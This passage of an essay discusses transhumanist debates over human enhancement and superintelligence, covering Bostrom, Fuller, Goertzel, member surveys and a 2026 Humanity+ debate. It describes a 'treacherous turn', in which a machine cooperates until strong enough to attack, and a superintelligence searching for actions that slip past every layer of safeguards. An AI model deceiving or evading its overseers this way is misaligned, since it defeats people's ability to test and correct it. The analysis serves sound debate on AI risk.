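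Brain-computer interfaces avoid that wait, but Bostrom doubted that healthy people would gain much from them. Implants carry risks such as infection and bleeding, and a device outside the body can provide many of the same benefits. A faster data connection is also not obviously useful, because the retina already sends the brain close to 10 million bits per second, and the harder task is making sense of the information.

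Machines have a large advantage in hardware. Bostrom estimated that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor of the time ran at roughly 2 billion cycles a second, or ten million times the rate. A machine wouldn't necessarily think that much faster, because a cycle is not equivalent to a neuron firing. But engineers can also add hardware without having to fit it inside a skull, and they can copy and edit software.

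He did argue for enhancing humans before building superintelligence, a case the FAQ had left unstated. Smarter people would probably build superintelligence sooner, but they might also get better at controlling it, which depends heavily on foresight. They would design the machine better without having to match its intelligence.

There may now be little time to enhance humans before superintelligence arrives. On his website, Bostrom writes that its birth is "presumably not very far off" and that people mostly wasted the years since his book, when they could have prepared. He also says that the FAQ feels "from another era". He doesn't explain why, so he isn't retracting it, but the forty or fifty years it gives for germ-line enhancement seem long now that he expects superintelligence soon.

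Bostrom's later work is more about living with advanced AI than getting ahead of it. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, he and Shulman discuss AIs with moral status and political rights, which humans would need a workable way to live with. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he asks what gives life meaning once technology has solved humanity's problems.

### Fuller's objection to Bostrom's caution

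The sociologist Steve Fuller thinks Bostrom has become a poor transhumanist. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he calls Bostrom's conception of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". He argues that Bostrom treats risk as a threat, while a proactionary thinker would also look for the opportunities in it.

Fuller's model is Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who planned for life after a nuclear war. Fuller credits this kind of planning with benefits, including the internet, even though the war never happened. He also thinks a disaster is much more likely to kill a substantial part of humanity than all of it.

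These examples don't fit extinction because they all leave someone to benefit, whereas extinction leaves nobody to adapt or learn. When Fuller claims that some people would probably survive, he is disagreeing with Bostrom about the odds, which doesn't show that trying to prevent extinction is contrary to transhumanism. Fuller concedes that people who don't survive a transition might not approve of it as the survivors do.

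The movement's history also counts against his view. *Transhumanism and AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky as evidence that transhumanism is compatible with caution about AI. Even Max More, who originated the proactionary principle, thinks a clear view of the risks enriches transhumanism, though he worries that dwelling on catastrophe can make it seem inevitable, or even desirable.

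Fuller also complains that Bostrom draws a sharp line between humans and machines and leaves out cyborgs. He says Bostrom refuses to consider that being human might not depend on having the body of *Homo sapiens*. That claim is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's work on uploading, which includes a 130-page report with Sandberg in 2008 on the technology it would require. Bostrom doesn't rely on cyborgs because he thinks machines are likely to improve faster than people can merge with them.

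### Goertzel's case against expecting doom

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, accepts much more of Bostrom's argument. In *Superintelligence*, a review with the same main title as the book, Goertzel (2015) agrees that superintelligence is very likely possible and that a self-improving machine could reach it. He expects dramatic changes in the world well within 16 years of the first human-level AI, which is faster than More expects, but he is optimistic about the result.

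Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel objects that an outcome can be possible without being probable. He points out that physics in principle allows a person's head to reassemble itself as a three-headed robotic chicken, and nobody worries about that. He accepts that most possible minds may be indifferent to humans, but argues that people will build an AI, teach it and live with it rather than pick one at random from all possible minds.

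Goertzel also thinks some of Bostrom's examples apply only to machines that maximize a fixed reward. Such a machine might paralyze people's faces into permanent smiles if told to make them smile. An AI that absorbed human values through long contact with people might not make this mistake, though he admits it could learn the wrong lessons.

The best reply on Bostrom's behalf is that even a modest chance of extinction justifies a great deal of work on safety. Whether it also justifies tight restrictions on AI research is less clear, because Goertzel expects advanced AI to help protect humanity from other disasters, and restrictions would delay that help.

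Goertzel's argument from upbringing also has a weakness, because he tends to agree with Bostrom that an AI with friendly goals would probably end up pursuing different ones if it were free to modify itself. Its upbringing can guarantee less as its goals change. Goertzel thinks later experience would also shape the AI, but this experience would not necessarily make it care about humans, least of all those who chose to stay unenhanced.

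He suggests using weaker AIs to study the "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates until it is strong enough to attack. Such experiments could show which designs and kinds of training make betrayal more likely. Cooperation in these experiments would be harder to interpret, since a machine planning a treacherous turn would also cooperate while it was weak.

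## Member surveys and the 2026 Humanity+ debate

More, Vita-More, Bostrom and Goertzel wrote as individuals, and ordinary members may have held different views. The WTA polled its members three times in the 2000s, and other groups surveyed the wider movement in 2012 and 2013.

### What WTA members wanted

*The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes 2007) reports that more than 1,100 members answered the first two polls, and that about 45 percent of them lived in the United States. It dates the polls to 2004 and 2005, but *Politics of the WTA* (Hughes 2006) dates the first to 2003.

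| What the WTA asked in 2005 | Yes |
| --- | --- |
| Do people have a right to extend their mental and physical capacities with technology? | 95% |
| Does openness to new technology give better odds than trying to ban it? | 94% |
| Would it be good if people could become many times more intelligent? | 92% |
| Does your ethical code cover all sentient beings, including artificial intellects? | 81% |
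| Would you consider uploading if you could not stay conscious any other way? | 78% |

Nearly all respondents supported greater intelligence, but the WTA asked only whether it would be good, not whether people would need it to cope with machines. The question on uploading was about staying alive.

The question about bans closely follows article 3 of the 1998 Declaration, which the board left out in 2009. Four years earlier, 94 percent of respondents had agreed with it, so member objections probably weren't the reason the board dropped it. But the question was about new technology in general, and some respondents might have made an exception for AI.

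These figures also make the members look more united than they were, because Hughes listed the ten statements that drew the most agreement. He did so because the WTA wanted a ten-question test of whether someone was a transhumanist. Members were more divided on politics. In 2005, Hughes counted 22 percent libertarians and 17 percent socialists, while 12 percent said they were not political.

### Whether members expected to coexist with posthumans

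The WTA released its third survey on 15 January 2008. The next day Reynolds (2008), a critic of the movement, wrote in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that two of the results had surprised him. Only 46 percent of respondents believed that humans and posthumans could "coexist in one society and polity", despite the argument in the FAQ that laws and institutions could make this work. Almost a third expected emerging technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040".

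Reynolds inferred that a majority foresaw serious conflict between enhanced and unenhanced people. He doesn't give the number of respondents or the answers they could choose from. If members could answer "don't know", the remaining 54 percent would include the undecided. The WTA had offered that answer in its earlier question on religion, and 4 percent chose it. If 4 percent were also undecided about coexistence, only half said no, which isn't a majority.

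Respondents could firmly answer no without predicting violence. Posthumans might have their own governments or settle other planets, as Bostrom suggested in 1998, or everyone might choose enhancement, leaving no unenhanced humans to coexist with. Still, 46 percent is low for an association whose members had so strongly favored enhancement. Many evidently wanted people to become posthuman but were not confident that posthumans and unenhanced humans could share a society.

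Reynolds also took "cataclysmic" to mean that members expected a bad outcome. In a later survey, Hughes used almost the same statement, with 2050 as the date, and found that agreement with it correlated with support for the Singularity. Some members may therefore have taken the word to mean sudden and enormous rather than disastrous.

### Who expected a Singularity

The 2013 survey covered the audience of the IEET, the think tank Hughes ran, not members of Humanity+. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) reports that almost half of the respondents supported both transhumanism and "singularitarianism", a quarter supported only transhumanism, and a third supported neither. So about a third of the transhumanists surveyed were indifferent or hostile to the idea of a Singularity.

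It is not clear what the supporters had in mind. Only 52 percent of them expected cataclysmic change by 2050, compared with 31 percent of everyone else. Hughes pointed out that a person could also believe in the Singularity and dread it.

He described a disagreement over enhancement. Some singularitarians thought that greater-than-human intelligence would soon solve all of humanity's problems, so enhancing people was pointless compared with bringing about a good Singularity quickly. Many transhumanists dismissed this as religious belief in a "TechnoRapture". But every group in the audience, including enthusiasts for enhancement, wanted the IEET to give more priority to reducing global catastrophic risks.

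An open online poll in July 2012 had similar results. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reports that 85.1 percent of the 818 respondents named brain enhancement as a top ambition, making it the most common choice. Asked about the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5 percent predicted accelerating progress and then a Singularity, and 3.7 percent predicted human extinction. The answers add up to about 100 percent, so respondents apparently had to pick one, which left no accurate option for someone who expected a Singularity that killed everybody.

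All of these respondents chose to take part. Pellissier found many of his through the social media followers of a few well-known transhumanists, and one editor refused to link to the poll partly because of its methodology. The newest survey is thirteen years old. None of the published questions was about whether people must enhance themselves to live safely with superintelligent AI. Most respondents wanted to be smarter and many expected a Singularity, but they may have wanted to be smarter for other reasons.

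### The debate of 9 January 2026

Humanity+ brought together Yudkowsky, More, Sandberg and Vita-More, all once regulars on the Extropians' mailing list, for an unmoderated online discussion of AI. Giulio Prisco, who watched the edited video and openly sides with the transhumanists, described the discussion in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is more detailed, but it is unsigned and appears to be machine-written, so its quotations may not match the recording word for word.

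More wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, because it could end aging. He argued that everyone alive is dying, so not building AGI would also be an existential loss. On this view, AI is built first and then used to enhance humans. He also thought that preventing AI development would require so much top-down control that it would threaten human freedom.

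Aging is not an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, because humanity continues through its children. More's argument is stronger for someone who counts only the people alive today. It is stronger still for the old, because an 85-year-old would lose only a few years if AGI killed everyone, while a ten-year-old might lose seventy.

Vita-More's position is the clearest example of enhancement alongside AI. *AI and Human Change* (Vita-More, 2025), her invitation to the event, calls it "cognitive co-evolution", in which people keep "discerning, adopting, and adapting" as intelligence expands. Stellar Moments reports that she also saw value in merging with AI and did not want people to fear it. Her invitation does not explain what would stop AI from advancing too fast for people to keep up.

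On its web page, her Human+ AI Project rejects Yudkowsky's metaphors, such as the AI that turns the world into paperclips, saying that they assume rigid goals and leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. In the debate, Yudkowsky answered that a machine with a thousand objectives, "none of which is friendly to you", would treat people just as badly as a machine with one. His answer addresses the complaint about rigid goals, but not the suggestion that oversight could give the machine a friendly objective.

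The speakers also discussed "bilateral" alignment, in which humans and machines make concessions to each other. According to Stellar Moments, Vita-More proposed the idea because a system able to express preferences may deserve moral consideration. Mindplex does not name the speaker who raised it. Vita-More's project lists "bidirectional alignment" as a topic for a later discussion, so she is probably the source.

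The idea relies on bargaining, and a superintelligence would have little reason to bargain with people who had nothing it needed. Enhancement might help by giving humans more to offer. Vita-More said the four speakers were good people who had known each other for decades, and yet "We're not aligned." But the four have roughly equal power, so none of them depends on the others' goodwill.

### Sandberg on approximate safety and brain emulation

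Sandberg thought messy systems with unclear, changeable objectives resemble human brains. Nobody could prove such systems perfectly safe, but several layers of imperfect safeguards might make them safe enough. Engineers call this layering the Swiss cheese model, because every safeguard has holes and an accident happens only when the holes in all of them line up.

If each of three layers misses one dangerous action in ten and the layers fail independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three. A superintelligence could make the failures no longer independent by searching for an action that every layer misses. Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail and said the practical question was whether people could build enough of them. He said scattered defenders do well enough against computer viruses but not against nuclear weapons, and he placed AI somewhere between the two.

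He also defended whole brain emulation as another route to superintelligence. It would be slow and messy and require a lot of computing power, but AI is making it more feasible by driving down the cost of data centers. It would produce human minds in software, which would keep their human quirks and values "at least initially", in the words of Stellar Moments.

Copying a human brain has an advantage over building a mind from nothing, because the copy would already have human values and the designers would not have to work them out and write them down. But cheaper computing solves only part of the problem. Someone still has to scan a brain in enough detail, and the AI that makes computing cheap could become dangerous before the scanning works.

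### Yudkowsky's hope for augmented humans

Yudkowsky mainly objects to "black-box" methods, which produce systems whose inner workings nobody understands. He expects any superintelligence built this way to kill everyone, whether or not it is a language model. His alternative would be a "white-box" design that its builders understand thoroughly, but people's handling of AI so far has made him pessimistic about that too.

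Mindplex reports that he was skeptical of merging with AI, and his view of black boxes may explain why. A person who joined their brain to such a system would be connecting it to something whose aims nobody had checked. If the machine did most of the thinking, its aims would probably determine what the two did together.

He has "some hope" for making humans more intelligent. He said that "a lot of humans start out friendly" and that people can tell whether someone has become smarter. But developers can teach a young AI system to say the right things and still not know whether it will be on their side once it is far more capable than they are.

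Stellar Moments takes this to mean that people could verify that an augmented person was still friendly. That goes further than the quotation, since a test can show that someone has become smarter without showing that they have kept their values.

Human values such as kindness would probably survive small improvements in intelligence. Intelligence already varies a great deal among humans, and very clever people are not noticeably crueler than others. No such evidence exists for minds far beyond the human range. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* argues that most features of a mind disappear under strong goal-seeking unless something about them makes them last. The argument is about machines, but it also applies to people. Someone who is kind partly because they need other people's help might become less kind once they no longer need it.

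Yudkowsky's proposal for uploads is more careful than trusting a smarter person. A hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads would modify one of themselves, watch what changed, and continue step by step until they reached superintelligence or could solve alignment. They could presumably keep a copy of the original for comparison and restore it if something went wrong.

However, a modified upload that had stopped caring about the others might hide the change, which is the same treacherous turn that makes AI hard to test. Small errors could also add up. If each upgrade had a 99 percent chance of preserving an upload's values, those values would have only about a 60 percent chance of surviving fifty upgrades. It would be safer to stop upgrading the uploads once they were clever enough to work on alignment, which is all that Bostrom's 2014 argument for enhancing humans first requires.

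The other half of Yudkowsky's comparison is that nobody can check an AI in this way. In 2023, Quintin Pope disputed his pessimism in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Pope expected advances in capability to cause ordinary engineering problems, not to make all existing alignment techniques useless. If he is right, developers could also improve an AI in steps and correct it along the way, and humans would lose much of their advantage. Humans would still have a better starting point, because people know far more about how a kind person behaves than about how a new type of machine does.

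### Whether augmentation could arrive in time

AI is advancing faster than human augmentation. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco's AI circles think recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, may be only months away. This is informal talk rather than a forecast, but some kinds of enhancement would come too late even if self-improvement took much longer. A child born in 2027 from an embryo selected for intelligence would turn twenty in 2047, and uploading has no expected date.

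Yudkowsky's hope therefore depends on the global halt he calls for. He imagined the United States and China agreeing that nobody would build superintelligence, and bombing North Korea's data centers with conventional weapons if it broke the ban. Sandberg took this idea seriously because treaties strongly influence how states behave. But he expected a ban on AI to be harder to monitor than one on nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons require huge enrichment plants, while AI keeps getting smaller and more efficient.

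If the plan relied on embryo selection, the ban would have to hold for at least twenty years while cheating became easier. Drugs or implants might take less time, though Bostrom had little hope for implants. A ban would also interfere with Sandberg's route, brain emulation, which he expected AI to help make affordable. Max More would object that enforcing a ban for decades is the kind of control he fears.

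### Torres's charge of a hidden agenda

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks warnings like Yudkowsky's conceal what Yudkowsky wants. The charge appears in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, which discusses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) reports being an active member from 2009 to 2019 of what they call the TESCREAL movement, a cluster of futurist ideologies that includes transhumanism.

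Torres argues that the two men oppose building superintelligence only until someone can control it, and then want it to bring about a posthuman utopia. Torres also thinks they count posthuman descendants as part of "humanity", so *Homo sapiens* could die out without "human extinction". On this view, the species would end whether an uncontrolled superintelligence killed it or a controlled one replaced it. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, extends this argument to most of the movement, whose members want to become posthuman themselves.

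The aim is stated fairly openly. In a 2024 report that Torres quotes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote that it wants humanity to build smarter-than-human systems, "but only once we know how to do so safely." Yudkowsky's transhumanism has been public since the 1990s, and the essay *varieties of doom* describes LessWrong, the forum he founded, as driven by the quest to defeat death. Torres's complaint about the book is fairer if the book leaves this out, because a reader could easily take it as a case for never building superintelligence.

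Whether Yudkowsky's warning is true also doesn't depend on what he hopes for later. Torres agrees with the warning and expects an uncontrollable superintelligence to kill everyone by default. The two disagree about what a halt is for. Yudkowsky would use the time to make superintelligence safe, perhaps with the help of augmented humans. Torres wants a permanent ban because they doubt that anyone could keep control of a system that constantly rewrites itself. This doubt would also apply to uploads that kept rewriting themselves.

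The charge of replacement is harder to answer. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as accepting that a living person might choose eternal youth without "brain upgrades", but questioning whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have enhanced ones. If everyone came to agree with him, *Homo sapiens* would end within a few generations, without violence and without anyone losing the right to refuse enhancement for themselves. Yudkowsky was giving his own opinion, however, and Article 8 of the Declaration leaves such decisions to personal choice, so parents who wanted an unenhanced child could appeal to it.
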